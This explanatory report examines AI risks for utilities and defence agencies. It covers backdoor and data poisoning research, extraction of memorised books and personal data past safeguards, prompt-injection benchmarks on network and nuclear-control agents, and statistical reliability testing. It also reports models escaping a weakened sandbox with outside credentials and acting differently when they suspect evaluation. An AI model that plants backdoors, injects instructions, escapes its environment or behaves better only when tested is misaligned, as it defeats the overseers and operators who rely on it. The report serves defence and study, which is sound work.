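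Delaying the copies is an easier defence. The same researchers estimated that if Wikipedia waited a day instead of five minutes before finalising its copies, editors would catch 90 per cent of malicious edits in time, up from 50 per cent. The copies would then contain a fifth as much vandalism. Delay works only if editors can recognise the bad edits, which is harder when the text looks harmless to a person.

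Graf and colleagues suggest that developers remove comments before training, or be suspicious of text added to a page between two crawls. They did not measure how much either would help.

Any filter would have to be extremely accurate. If it removed 99 per cent of 500,000 poisoned documents, 5,000 would remain, twice as many as in the run in which the model still occasionally produced the harmful command. Removing 60 per cent of 250 documents would leave 100, too few for the gibberish backdoor, but an attacker who expected the filter could plant more.

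Draganov and colleagues tested 11 defences that inspect or alter fine-tuning data, and none reliably stopped their poisoning attack. In one test, they told a language model exactly how the poisoning worked and asked it to remove suspicious examples. In another, a model rephrased every answer. They also trained a classifier on samples of the poison, but it identified the right category only about 30 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing among the five categories. However, in most tests they poisoned the whole data set, and the attack's success in three further models ranged from 6 to 96 per cent, depending on the model and the target.

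Further training on clean data has had mixed results against backdoors. It did not remove the one in Hu and colleagues' agents, but it worked better against Souly and colleagues' language-switching backdoor. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model that Souly and colleagues had poisoned during fine-tuning, about 100 corrective examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30 per cent. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, 2,000 examples cut it almost to zero. But these examples targeted the planted behaviour by teaching the models to answer in English even when the question was in German. A developer facing an unknown backdoor wouldn't know which behaviour to correct.

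Developers can also question a finished model to see whether it reveals unusual loyalties or behaviour. In the hidden-preference experiments, such audits sometimes detected the poisoning but did worse when the preference appeared only after a password. Li and colleagues found that a defence designed for one stage of fine-tuning rarely stopped attacks at another, so a developer would need several defences.

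Anthropic argues that defenders have some advantage, because the attacker must commit to the poison first and the developer can then inspect both the data and the model. This advantage is greatest when the developer has some idea of what to look for, but the failed filters show that even someone who knows the method may not find the poison.

Hu and colleagues therefore recommend checking what an agent does. Whatever the trigger, the harmful command must appear before it runs, so other software can block it or ask a person to approve it. They did not measure how well this defence works, but it suits bounded deployment. It is less useful for a model that only gives advice, because there is no command to block. For example, a backdoor could make an alarm assistant rank a dangerous fault last.

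### Poisoning a utility's own data

When a utility fine-tunes a model on its own records, an attacker has a much smaller data set to poison than the web. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on data sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. In each case, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples made the language-switching backdoor work more than 80 per cent of the time. If the same held for a utility with 100,000 maintenance records, a contractor could plant a backdoor by writing fewer than one in 1,000 of them. None of these experiments used a utility's data, and a behaviour more complicated than switching languages might need more examples.

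The attacker would need access to those records. The utility therefore has an advantage over a company that trains on the web, because the utility can know who wrote each record and limit who may change it. It can also keep an untouched copy of the records and check the training data against it before training.

Buying fine-tuning data or components removes much of that advantage. A data set written by someone else's model could carry a preference that no one can detect by reading it. Li and colleagues also warn about adapters, small add-on files that change how a model behaves. People share them freely online, and an attacker can publish one that contains a backdoor. Even harmless fine-tuning examples can weaken a model's safety training, so a utility should repeat its safety tests every time it fine-tunes a model.

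Poisoning the documents that an assistant searches is simpler still. It requires no model training, and a single false document can be enough if the assistant finds it and the operator believes it, as in the grid control-room example. The document might contain a false fact or, in a prompt injection, hidden instructions. Hu and colleagues cite earlier research in which attackers planted backdoors through an agent's memory or document store, but they point out that such attacks need access that an ordinary web user doesn't have.

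This kind of poisoning is also easier to undo, because staff can delete the false document once they find it, whereas they may have to replace a model that has a backdoor in its weights. Few utilities could inspect the web text behind a commercial model, even if its developer allowed it. But they can control who adds documents to their own library, which is probably a better use of a small security team's time.

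## Can sensitive data be recovered from a model?

A utility that fine-tunes a model on its own records can guard against poisoning by controlling who writes them. But fine-tuning also puts those records into a model that other people will query, and Khlaaf and her co-authors warned in 2024 that an adversary could extract such information.

Researchers have since recovered almost entire books from commercial language models. They know much less about whether someone could recover secrets that appear only a few times in a private archive, which matter more to a power company or an intelligence agency. An assistant with access to files it shouldn't see can also reveal secrets without having memorized them.

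### Four routes of exposure

Memorization is a flaw in the model. If the weights have stored a substation's access procedure, for example, a user who types the right prompt may be able to extract it. The weights don't record who is allowed to read the procedure, so the permissions on the original file don't protect the copy in the model.

An assistant that uses retrieval can expose the same procedure by opening the file for someone who shouldn't see it. In that case the model has worked as intended but the access control has failed, and an ordinary search engine with the same permissions would expose the file too. An assistant makes this failure easier to exploit because a user can ask a vague question without knowing that the file exists.

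Employees can also give secrets away by typing them into an outside service. The provider might use the material for future training or keep it in temporary storage that it can see, as German explains in *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (2026). This is also a failure of access control, because the employer no longer controls who holds the information. Weak official tools make outside services more tempting. One US official told Vincent that a personal Claude subscription at home did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems, though the official did not mention using it for sensitive material.

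A model can also infer a secret from facts that are harmless on their own. Suppose a water company publishes a tender for a replacement pump, a job advert that names its control software, and a notice of planned maintenance. A model given all three might work out which station will be running without a spare, and when. The model would be working as intended, and the user would be allowed to read every document. The company can limit which internal files its assistant combines, but it can't stop outsiders from combining public documents.

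### How researchers measure extraction

The standard test uses a 100-token passage from the training data. Researchers give the model the first 50 tokens and count the passage as extracted if the model produces the next 50 exactly, as Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues explain in *Extracting books from production language models* (2026). Fifty tokens is roughly 38 words, which a model would very rarely match by chance.

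The test assumes that the attacker already has half the passage, which is sometimes realistic. For example, a government might release a report with some sentences blacked out, and a model trained on the full version might fill them in. But a spy who knows nothing about a document would find it much harder to extract its contents from a model.

A single attempt can also understate the risk. Models usually pick each token at random from several likely ones, so the same prompt can produce different answers. If the model gives the secret with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is:

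1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt to extract a piece of data has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is about 10 per cent after 100 attempts, 63 per cent after 1,000 and 95 per cent after 3,000. Limiting each user's queries therefore helps, unless the attacker has many accounts.

However, the attacker also has to recognise the secret, whereas researchers already know it and can check for it. Someone who asks for a phone number 1,000 times may receive hundreds of different numbers, with nothing to show which one is real. The formula gives the chance that the secret appears somewhere in the output, which is higher than the chance that an attacker learns it.

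Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, trace research on this problem to 2021, when Carlini and others recovered personal details word for word from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Later work found that memorization rose by a roughly constant amount each time the model's size, or the number of copies of a passage in the training data, was multiplied by the same factor. Extraction was also more likely when the prompt contained a longer stretch of the original text. In 2023 researchers got an early version of ChatGPT to print training text despite its safeguards.

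### Books, near copies and contact details

Ahmed and colleagues tested whether newer safeguards had solved the problem. In August and September 2025 they tried to extract 13 books from four commercial models, giving each model a short opening passage and then repeatedly asking it to continue. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. These were the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

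| Model | Share of the book recovered | Attempts needed to get past safeguards | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 258 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | None | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | None | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 5,179 | $1.37 |

Each row describes one run, and the researchers used different settings for each model, so the table does not rank the models. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. Claude also reproduced more than 94 per cent of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. As a check, the researchers tested all four models on a novel published on 31 July 2025, after their training data ended, and none could continue even its opening.

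These results show that a customer without access to a model's weights can extract memorized text despite the company's safeguards. But famous books are an easy target because the web contains many copies and quotations. The researchers mostly chose books that another model was known to have memorized, and even so, most of their experiments with books in copyright recovered 10 per cent or less of the text. A utility's network plan that appeared once in the training data would probably be much harder to extract. All four models are now old, although Ahmed and colleagues found that their method still worked on some of the systems in December 2025.

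Checking only for exact matches misses some leaks. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) also counted answers that differed from the original by a few tokens. In one example, they gave Llama 1 13B, a Meta model, a passage from *The Great Gatsby*. It produced the exact continuation with probability 0.1431, or about one time in seven. Two slightly altered versions had probabilities of 0.1477 and 0.0671, so the chance of getting any of the three was 0.3579. Over five attempts, the formula above gives a 54 per cent chance of seeing the exact text and an 89 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the three versions.

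The team then tested OLMo 2 32B, an open model, on passages from Wikipedia. It counted a passage as extractable if the model had at least a 0.001 chance of producing it. It found that 1.42 per cent of passages were extractable word for word, and 2.57 per cent if small differences were allowed. The higher figure is the relevant one for secrets such as a description of a plant's defences, which reveals just as much with a few words changed, but not for a phone number, which is useless with one wrong digit.

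Nazare and colleagues looked for contact details in seven small models with 1 billion to 7 billion parameters. They took English web pages containing 4,695 email addresses, 9,005 Twitter handles and 3,000 phone numbers, and prompted each model with the 200 tokens before each detail. They then translated the prompts into French, German, Italian and Spanish. The models still produced some of the details, even though the team found no sign that the translations had ever been online. Models with better multilingual skills reproduced a larger share of the details they had leaked in English.

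A developer who tests for leaks only in English could therefore miss some. But the models leaked far less when the researchers paraphrased the prompts, even in English. Faithful translations worked better than loose rewordings, so an attacker would still need to know in detail what the original page said. Someone who knows that much often already has the page and the phone number.

### When a match does not prove memorization

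A model can also reproduce text that it never saw in training. In the simplest case, a user types a sentence and asks the model to repeat it. In a less obvious case, described in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) used a published extraction method to get Llama 2 13B to produce the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's well-known line about missing every shot you don't take. The same method also produced a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model was trained. The method therefore could not show that the model had memorized Gretzky's line, although it may well have.

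The paper, published in July, proposes that researchers run the same procedure, as a control, on similar text that the model cannot have seen, and claim memorization only when the training text scores clearly higher. The team compared 5,000 Wikipedia passages from OLMo 2 32B's training data with 5,000 from articles dated after that data ends. When the model had to produce only ten tokens, it matched 7.54 per cent of the training passages and 1.84 per cent of the unseen ones. About a quarter of the apparent extraction could therefore have been good guessing.

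At 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74 per cent and 0.04 per cent. The second figure came from a single passage, which turned out to contain text from the model's training data. The standard test is therefore reliable, but a matching phrase or two is not enough to support a claim.

For finer judgements, the researchers score each passage by the probability that the model would produce it. They then rank a suspect passage among the unseen ones:

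(1 + number of unseen passages that score at least as high) ÷ (1 + total number of unseen passages)

The result must not exceed a false-alarm rate that the researchers chose in advance. With 5,000 unseen passages and a limit of 0.1 per cent, at most four may match or beat the suspect passage. With only 99, the lowest possible result is 1 per cent, so a stricter limit would need more unseen passages.

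An outside chatbot might print something that looks like a utility's own maintenance procedure without having been trained on it, because much of the wording in such documents is standard and a good model could guess it. The utility could check whether the chatbot reproduces procedures written after its training ended equally well. If so, the match is poor evidence of a leak.

Cooper and colleagues also distinguish between what a model has memorized and what anyone could extract. They compared *The Da Vinci Code*, which was in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B, with a later book by the same author. By that comparison, the model had memorized 68.5 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code*. But only 12.3 per cent of the book was in passages that the model would almost certainly produce word for word within 100,000 attempts. Some of the other memorized passages were so unlikely to be produced that an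 attacker sending 1,000 queries a second would need several times the age of the universe to extract them.

The researchers could detect those passages because they had both the book and the model's weights. An outsider with neither could not do this, but someone who stole the weights could use the same calculation to check whether a suspected passage was in the training data. This is another reason to guard the weights of a model trained on secrets.

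### The Pentagon's plan to train on classified data

In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing whether to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. The companies' models could already use classified documents to answer questions, but they were not trained on those documents. Training would put surveillance reports and battlefield assessments into the models' weights, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*.

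The plan had several safeguards. Training would use a copy of the model in a data centre accredited for classified work. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a security clearance. The Pentagon also intended to try the method first on unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images.

These measures deal mainly with outsiders and the AI companies, and do little about the Pentagon's own users. According to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*, Aalok Mehta, who formerly led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, warned that people could receive information above their clearance if the whole department used the same model.

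Even among people with the same clearance, intelligence agencies restrict secrets to those who need them for their work. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst, gave German the example of an Iraq specialist who should never see reports from secret sources on Chinese military technology. If one model had learned from reports on both subjects, the specialist could ask it for the names of the sources on China.

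The agency could train a separate model on each restricted set of reports, but no model could connect facts from two sets. With ten sets, it would need up to 1,023 models to cover every combination that a person might be allowed to see. It could also train a single model to refuse improper requests. But in the book experiments, two commercial models reproduced copyrighted text without any attempt to bypass their safeguards, and the safeguards on the other two eventually failed.

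Deleting sensitive data from a model is a legal problem as well as a technical one. Executive Order 12333, the main presidential order on American intelligence work, is based on the assumption that agencies hold information as separate records that they can label, search and delete. In November 2024, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued guidance that applied the existing rules on keeping and searching data to agencies that fine-tune models on data the order covers. Feldman (2026) objects in *The Collection Fallacy* that model weights do not store information as separate records. An agency required to delete a report after a set period could remove the file but not its traces in the model.

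Since March, the Pentagon's public steps have been about using models on classified networks. In May it announced agreements with eight companies, covering networks that hold secret data and some that are more sensitive, according to Breaking Defense (2026). DW reported that the stated purpose was "lawful operational use". It remains unclear whether any company has started training a model on classified data.

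The Pentagon's break with Anthropic shows a practical drawback of training a model on secret data. Emil Michael told Vincent that about 90 per cent of classified work had moved to other companies' models by September. He wanted several suppliers because the leading model changes so often. Documents kept in a separate library can be used with whichever model is best at the time. If the Pentagon had trained Claude on its secrets, it would have had to repeat the training on each replacement and then dispose safely of the old weights.

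### Retrieval, differential privacy and unlearning

Retrieval avoids memorization by keeping secrets out of the model's weights. In German's example, an analyst asks a commercial model on a secure server how many American warships are in the Persian Gulf. The software searches only the library she is cleared to read, and it can erase the session afterwards. She can't extract secrets about China, because neither the library nor the model contains them.

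This only works if every document is in the right library. The Pentagon began a pilot in October that uses AI to manage how it classifies and declassifies information, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026). Officials blame outdated procedures for "dysfunction". Better labels would make retrieval safer, but if the AI classified a secret report too low, an assistant could pass it to anyone cleared for that lower level.

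Retrieval also costs money and makes an assistant somewhat less useful. Agencies have to convert handwritten notes and unusual file formats into searchable text, maintain permissions and monitor the system for errors. Nicolas Chaillan, who founded one supplier, put the market for this kind of work at about $2 billion. He and Raymond, whose company prepares the files, both favour retrieval and have a commercial interest in it. Emily Harding, a former CIA analyst now at a think-tank, sees a "Catch-22" in which an assistant can't do its job without being given too much information.

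Fine-tuning can still teach a model how an organisation writes and works. AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, has published a description of a two-stage process. A model first learns military vocabulary and the structure of a briefing from unclassified text, then trains on classified libraries in a system cut off from the internet. An agency could stop after the first stage and supply the classified material through retrieval. The model would miss any patterns it might have learned from that material, but the agency would avoid most of the risk.

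Differential privacy is for organisations that do want to train on sensitive records. It limits how much any one record can affect the finished model. Take two data sets, D and D′, that are identical except for one record. For any set of possible results S, a differentially private training method M must satisfy:

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ

The number ε sets the strength of the protection, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. If ε is 0.1, adding a record can make any result at most about 11 per cent more likely, apart from that allowance. If ε is 8, the limit is a factor of almost 3,000, which guarantees very little. The usual method calculates each record's effect on the weights separately, caps it, and adds random noise. The noise hides individual records but makes the model less accurate.

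In *Exploring the Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026) compared this with other methods on 5,000 artificial medical records. They added 100 records of invented patients, each taking a medicine with a made-up name, and repeated some of these records up to 64 times. They then fine-tuned two models, of about 4 billion and 20 billion parameters, and measured how readily each predicted the invented medicines.

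Ordinary fine-tuning taught the models the most about medical records but also made them leak a lot of private data. Removing names and addresses before training gave little protection, because the software did not flag the medicines as private. A utility could make the same mistake by deleting engineers' names from a maintenance log but leaving in the alarm settings.

Differential privacy with ε = 8 greatly reduced the leakage, even for records repeated 64 times, but it made the models noticeably worse at predicting new records. The formal guarantee at that setting is weak, and it weakens further when the same secret appears in many records, which is normal in intelligence files. An agency therefore could not count on the same protection with its own data.

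Zhao and colleagues found a better balance between privacy and usefulness by having another model rewrite each record, replacing rare details with plausible fictional ones. This takes extra computing and has no mathematical guarantee of privacy. It suits medical research, where common patterns matter more than one patient's history, better than it suits a control room, where an engineer may need to know the unusual setting on one old turbine. If the rewriting model belongs to an outside company, the organisation also has to send that company the original records.

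Unlearning adjusts a trained model's weights to try to remove information. It is attractive because retraining a large model is expensive and people often discover sensitive records only after training. But earlier research that Nazare and colleagues cite found that a fact deleted in English typically survived in Spanish or Chinese. An agency would have to test every language its adversaries might use, along with many wordings.

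Even a long series of failed extraction attempts would not prove that the secret was gone from the model. The July paper says its own test can support a claim that a model memorised a passage, but can't show that it didn't. To be certain, an organisation would have to go back to a version of the model from before it was trained on the record and repeat all the later training without that record. If the model instead retrieved the record from a document library, the organisation could delete the document, along with any copies and saved sessions.

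## Can the reliability of these models be shown before use?

A long run of correct answers can put an upper limit on how often a model fails, as long as the tests resemble the conditions of use, but it can't prove that the model will never make a mistake. Similarly, repeated failed attempts to extract a secret from a model can't prove that the model no longer contains it.

For a narrow model with predictable inputs, that ceiling may be low enough to be useful. Establishing one is much harder for a language model that reads text written by strangers, because an attacker can look for inputs that ordinary tests leave out.

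### Conditions missing from the training data

The simplest cause of brittleness is that the patterns a model learned from its training data no longer hold in the conditions where it is used. In 2021, for example, the US Air Force tested an experimental program for recognising targets. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program did well when it had to find one surface-to-surface missile using a sensor that viewed it at an angle. When it had to find several missiles using a second sensor with a view from almost directly above, it was right only about 25 per cent of the time.

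The 90 per cent in the headline was the program's own estimate of how likely it was to be right, not a test result. Major General Daniel Simpson, who described the test, called the program "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data the Air Force had supplied. False confidence is dangerous because staff may use confidence scores to decide what to check. If they had reviewed only the identifications with less than 80 per cent confidence, they could have missed most of the errors.

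The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the result doesn't show which change caused the problem. The program was also experimental and is now five years old. Simpson did not want the Air Force to give up on AI for this work. More varied training data would help, but it is harder for an army to photograph an enemy's missiles than for a car maker to photograph pedestrians.

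Weather can have a similar effect. Military Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, in which the Maven system correctly identified about 60 per cent of objects, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures are also old now.

In a 2025 Air Force trial, AI software produced battle plans quickly, but some contained subtle errors (Breaking Defense, 2025). For example, the software might match an infrared-guided weapon to a target without allowing for cloud (The War Zone, *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*). A reviewer needs more expertise to notice such an error than to reject an absurd plan.

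Industrial controllers can meet unfamiliar conditions as soon as they are deployed. Developers often train them in simulators, and Chigullapally, Vittala and colleagues (2026) point out in *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry* that no simulation matches reality perfectly. A robotic arm that works flawlessly in simulation may misjudge its grip on a factory floor. Yokogawa introduced its gas-plant agents in phases, which gives engineers a chance to spot such differences early. But a phased trial tests the agents only under the weather, raw materials and equipment faults that occur during it.

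### Inputs chosen by an adversary

An attacker can search for the conditions in which a model performs badly. For *Baiting AI*, Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues (2026) built a physical rig that mixed liquids from two tanks in a third, using industrial controllers and network equipment. They trained five neural networks to detect interference with the process. When the researchers disturbed the process at random, the networks detected 84 to 99 per cent of the disturbances.

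A separate AI system then learned, by trial and error, which disturbances were likely to go unnoticed. The detection rate fell to about 70 per cent, and roughly half of the alarms were false. The attacking system had no information about how the detectors worked, and it evaded them even more often when given some. A buyer who saw only the results for random disturbances would have badly overestimated the protection.

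Forecasts are exposed in the same way. An attacker who alters the readings that a demand model receives could lead a grid company to prepare too little generation. *Detect, Repair and Audit* (2026) proposes a defence for virtual power plants, which are groups of small generators and batteries that a company runs as one. The defence includes a language model that searches equipment logs for signs of attack. This model can't change anything by itself, so its mistakes won't directly disconnect a generator. However, it considers only listed types of attack and reports nothing if none fits, so an empty report doesn't rule out a new kind of attack.

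### Instructions hidden in text

Prompt injection works because a language model receives its user's request and the documents it needs as one sequence of tokens. Developers train the model to obey the user and treat the documents as information, but nothing in the sequence enforces this distinction. An attacker can exploit this without access to the model by putting instructions in something it will read, such as a fault report or a supplier's email.

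*NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tested this on agents that manage communications networks. Each agent had a routine task, such as investigating lost data. It read a ticket, log or chat message about the task and then chose one tool. Some tools only fetched information, while another changed a device's configuration.

The researchers put attacks in 80 scenarios. Half were crude orders to ignore the rules, and half were plausible lies, such as a claim that a manager had already approved a change. They ran each scenario on three small models, for a total of 240 tests. They also included ten scenarios in which a change really had been approved, so that a defence couldn't succeed just by blocking everything.

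| Defence | Unsafe actions under attack | Approved changes carried out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | 100% |
| Safety instructions in the prompt | 25.6% | 100% |
| Marking outside text as untrusted | 18.3% | Not tested |
| Second check by a language model | 10.0% | Not tested |
| Blocking the configuration tool | 5.0% | 0% |
| Checking the approval records | 0% | 100% |

The most successful defence was ordinary software that looked up each proposed change in a separate approval system. An attacker could write anything in a ticket but could not alter the approval records, and the defence would fail if they could. Blocking the configuration tool stopped every unsafe change, but the agents still revealed the network's layout in 5 per cent of the attacks.

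Safety instructions helped some models much more than others. They cut one model's rate of unsafe actions from 59 to 4 per cent, but another's only from 96 to 64 per cent. An operator who switches models therefore can't assume that the old instructions will still work. The experiment used only imitation tools and small models, so the results don't predict how often a leading commercial agent would fail.

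Approval records are less useful when the model's output is information. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), injections hidden in industrial documents succeeded in 1,953 of 3,000 trials. Attacks meant to falsify predictive maintenance results succeeded 97 per cent of the time. A model can falsely report that a pump is healthy without anyone's approval, and the harm comes later, when nobody repairs the pump.

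*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether hostile messages could cause physical danger in a simulated nuclear control room. Five language-model agents ran the plant, in roles such as reactor operator and safety adviser. An attacker could pose as a regulator, manager or supplier, see part of the team's reaction, and try again for up to ten turns. An attack counted as successful only if the plant lost one of its six critical safety functions, so nobody had to judge whether a reply sounded harmful.

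The researchers replayed 149 recorded attacks against four models, and between 8.7 and 12.1 per cent succeeded, depending on the model. A larger test used fresh attacks on two of the models, and their order reversed. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate in the replay, at 8.7 per cent, but lost a safety function in 37.5 per cent of the fresh attacks. GPT-5.4 mini went from 11.4 to 23.7 per cent. The rates may have risen because fresh attacks can adapt when a model resists and recorded ones can't, but the two tests also used different mixes of scenarios.

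In one set of conditions, adding a safety adviser reduced successful attacks on GPT-5.4 mini from 20.8 to 1.4 per cent but increased those on Claude Haiku 4.5 from 33.3 to 43.1 per cent. The Claude adviser had approved many requests from impostors. Each figure comes from 72 sessions in a simplified text simulator, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. But a company can't test such a safeguard with one model and assume that it will protect another.

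### How engineers set a tolerable failure rate

Safety engineers first decide how often a dangerous failure would be tolerable, then look for evidence that a system meets that limit. IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a protection system that has to act no more than about once a year, each level corresponds to a range for the average probability that the system fails when needed. The last column shows how many tests without a failure would be needed to conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, that this probability is no higher than the upper end of the range.

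| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Clean tests required |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 29 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 299 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

The right level depends on the danger. Suppose a chemical tank would overflow once every 10 years without protection, and the company will tolerate one overflow every 10,000 years. The protection can then fail at most once in every 1,000 times it is needed, which SIL 3 provides.

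For equipment that controls a process continuously, the standard instead limits the number of dangerous failures per hour. Even SIL 1 requires fewer than one per 100,000 hours. These levels apply to systems that people rely on for safety, so a chatbot that searches manuals doesn't need a SIL. The standard also requires disciplined design and documentation, so good test results alone are not enough.

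### What a run of clean tests can prove

The number of tests follows from a short calculation. If a system fails each independent test with probability p, its chance of passing n tests in a row is:

(1 − p)^n

To get 95 per cent confidence, engineers find the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p. The result is a simple rule:

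p ≈ 3/n

After n tests without a failure, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, they therefore need about 30,000 tests without a failure, even if the true rate is far lower. If one test fails, they need about 47,000 in total.

This standard is hard to meet for the kind of narrow claim that Khlaaf and her co-authors want developers to make. To show that an alarm tool ranks a certain fault in its top three in all but one of 10,000 cases, a developer would need about 30,000 examples of that fault. Few plants have recorded so many. If the claim covered every alarm, a control room with 100 alarms a day could collect 30,000 examples in 300 days. A 30-day trial would give only 3,000, enough to support a claim that the failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000.

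Showing that a continuous controller meets the SIL 1 limit would take even longer, about 300,000 hours (34 years) without a dangerous failure. A company could run 34 copies for a year or use a simulator, but then it would have to show that the copies met varied enough conditions or that the simulator was accurate.

Engineers can check conventional software by testing it, reading the code or proving that it meets its specification. With a neural network, they have to rely more on testing.

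### When clean tests mislead

The 3/n rule works only if the tests are a fair sample of the conditions the system will face in service. Testing on thirty thousand missile images taken at an oblique angle would have given the Air Force no information about how the system performed on images taken from above. Suppose 1 per cent of a system's work falls in untested conditions, where it fails three times out of four. Its overall failure rate is then at least 0.75 per cent, or 75 times a limit of 1 in 10,000, even if it passed every test.

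The tests must also be independent of one another. A demand-forecasting model could make 30,000 accurate hourly predictions in mild weather, and the company would still know almost nothing about how accurate it would be in a record freeze.

Advanced AI models, unlike relief valves, may recognise when they are being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's two newest models expressed suspicion of being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledged that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. If a model is more careful when it detects a test, the results will overstate its reliability, and running more tests of the same kind won't correct that.

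The operator also has to repeat the tests after every update to the model. Software can run them quickly, but if the developer has adjusted the model to pass those tests, passing them shows little about how it will perform in other cases. The operator needs some tests that the developer hasn't seen.

The rule does not hold when an attacker chooses the inputs. A model that fails on one input in a million would look extremely reliable in random tests, but an attacker who found a failing input could use it every time. An attacker who planted a backdoor in the model would already know such an input.

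Attackers can also keep trying. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. When the model operated a computer through its screen without safeguards, the first injection succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and the figure rose to 78.6 per cent by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, it was 57.1 per cent by the 200th attempt. When the same model worked in a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. An injection rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer also states the task, the safeguards and the number of attempts.

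### Better models and fallible people

Supporters of rapid adoption can point to large improvements since those tests. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's figures from July. Attackers given 15 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0 per cent of cases, down from 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8. The equivalent rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 20.0 per cent. With one attempt, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.2 per cent of cases.

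The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no browser attack succeeded in 129 scenarios with extra safeguards from Anthropic that scan incoming text and block dangerous actions. By the same calculation as before, that is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 2.3 per cent. Without the safeguards, the measured rate was 3.7 per cent. Safeguards had a similar effect on the older Opus 4.5, cutting successful browser attacks from 8.0 to 1.4 per cent. Some of the progress therefore comes from the software around the model.

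Models have also become better at staying within their limits. Anthropic tested its models on more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened environment, where most tasks could be solved only by escaping. Claude Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the environment in 39 per cent of tasks, while Mythos 5.2, two versions later, did so in 3.1 per cent. The newer model's greater suspicion of tests makes this drop harder to interpret, but the drop is too large to dismiss.

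A more capable model isn't necessarily more resistant to attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public contest in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. They succeeded against every model, in 0.5 to 8.5 per cent of attempts depending on the model. Resistance depended more on the model's family and training method than on its capability. Comparisons between different companies' models are also uncertain. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that the security firm Gray Swan had trained the automated attacker in its test against Claude models, so the attacker may be more or less effective against other models.

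Even a success rate of 0.2 per cent per attempt, or 1 in 500, is 20 times a limit of 1 in 10,000. That could be acceptable for an assistant that searches manuals, where a person can check the source, but it would be far too high for an agent that reads emails from outside the company and can open a valve.

But people make mistakes too. Engineers often estimate that a trained person gets a routine step wrong between once in 1,000 tries and once in 100, and much more often under stress. The National Academies, which advise the US government, note in a report on Air Force AI that users will judge a system against the performance it replaces. If tired operators miss one dangerous alarm in 100 and an AI system misses one in 1,000, rejecting the system because nobody can show that it misses only one in 10,000 would make the plant less safe.

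That argument depends on a fair comparison that tests people, the AI and the two together on the same cases. In the Pentagon's older Maven figures, people did better than the AI. The pattern of mistakes matters as well as the average rate. Operators at 200 substations will make different mistakes on different days, but one model installed at all 200 could make the same mistake everywhere at once. An attacker who found text that fooled the model at one substation could try it at the others.

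Using several different models might reduce this danger. In the simulated control room, 50 of the 149 recorded attacks defeated at least one model, but none defeated all four, so none would have succeeded if every action had required all four to agree. Lee and colleagues treat this as a best case, because an attacker could adapt to all four models. Running four models would also cost more, take longer and probably block more legitimate actions.

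### A simple safety system around the model

A separate safety system can greatly reduce the amount of testing a model needs. Suppose a plant can tolerate one dangerous command in 100,000 decisions. If the model controls the equipment directly, the developer needs about 300,000 tests without a failure to show that it meets this limit. If a conventional limiter stops all but one in 1,000 dangerous commands, the model can issue one dangerous command in every 100 decisions, and about 300 tests without a failure can support that rate. The limiter needs about 3,000 such tests, or fewer if engineers can verify its rules directly.

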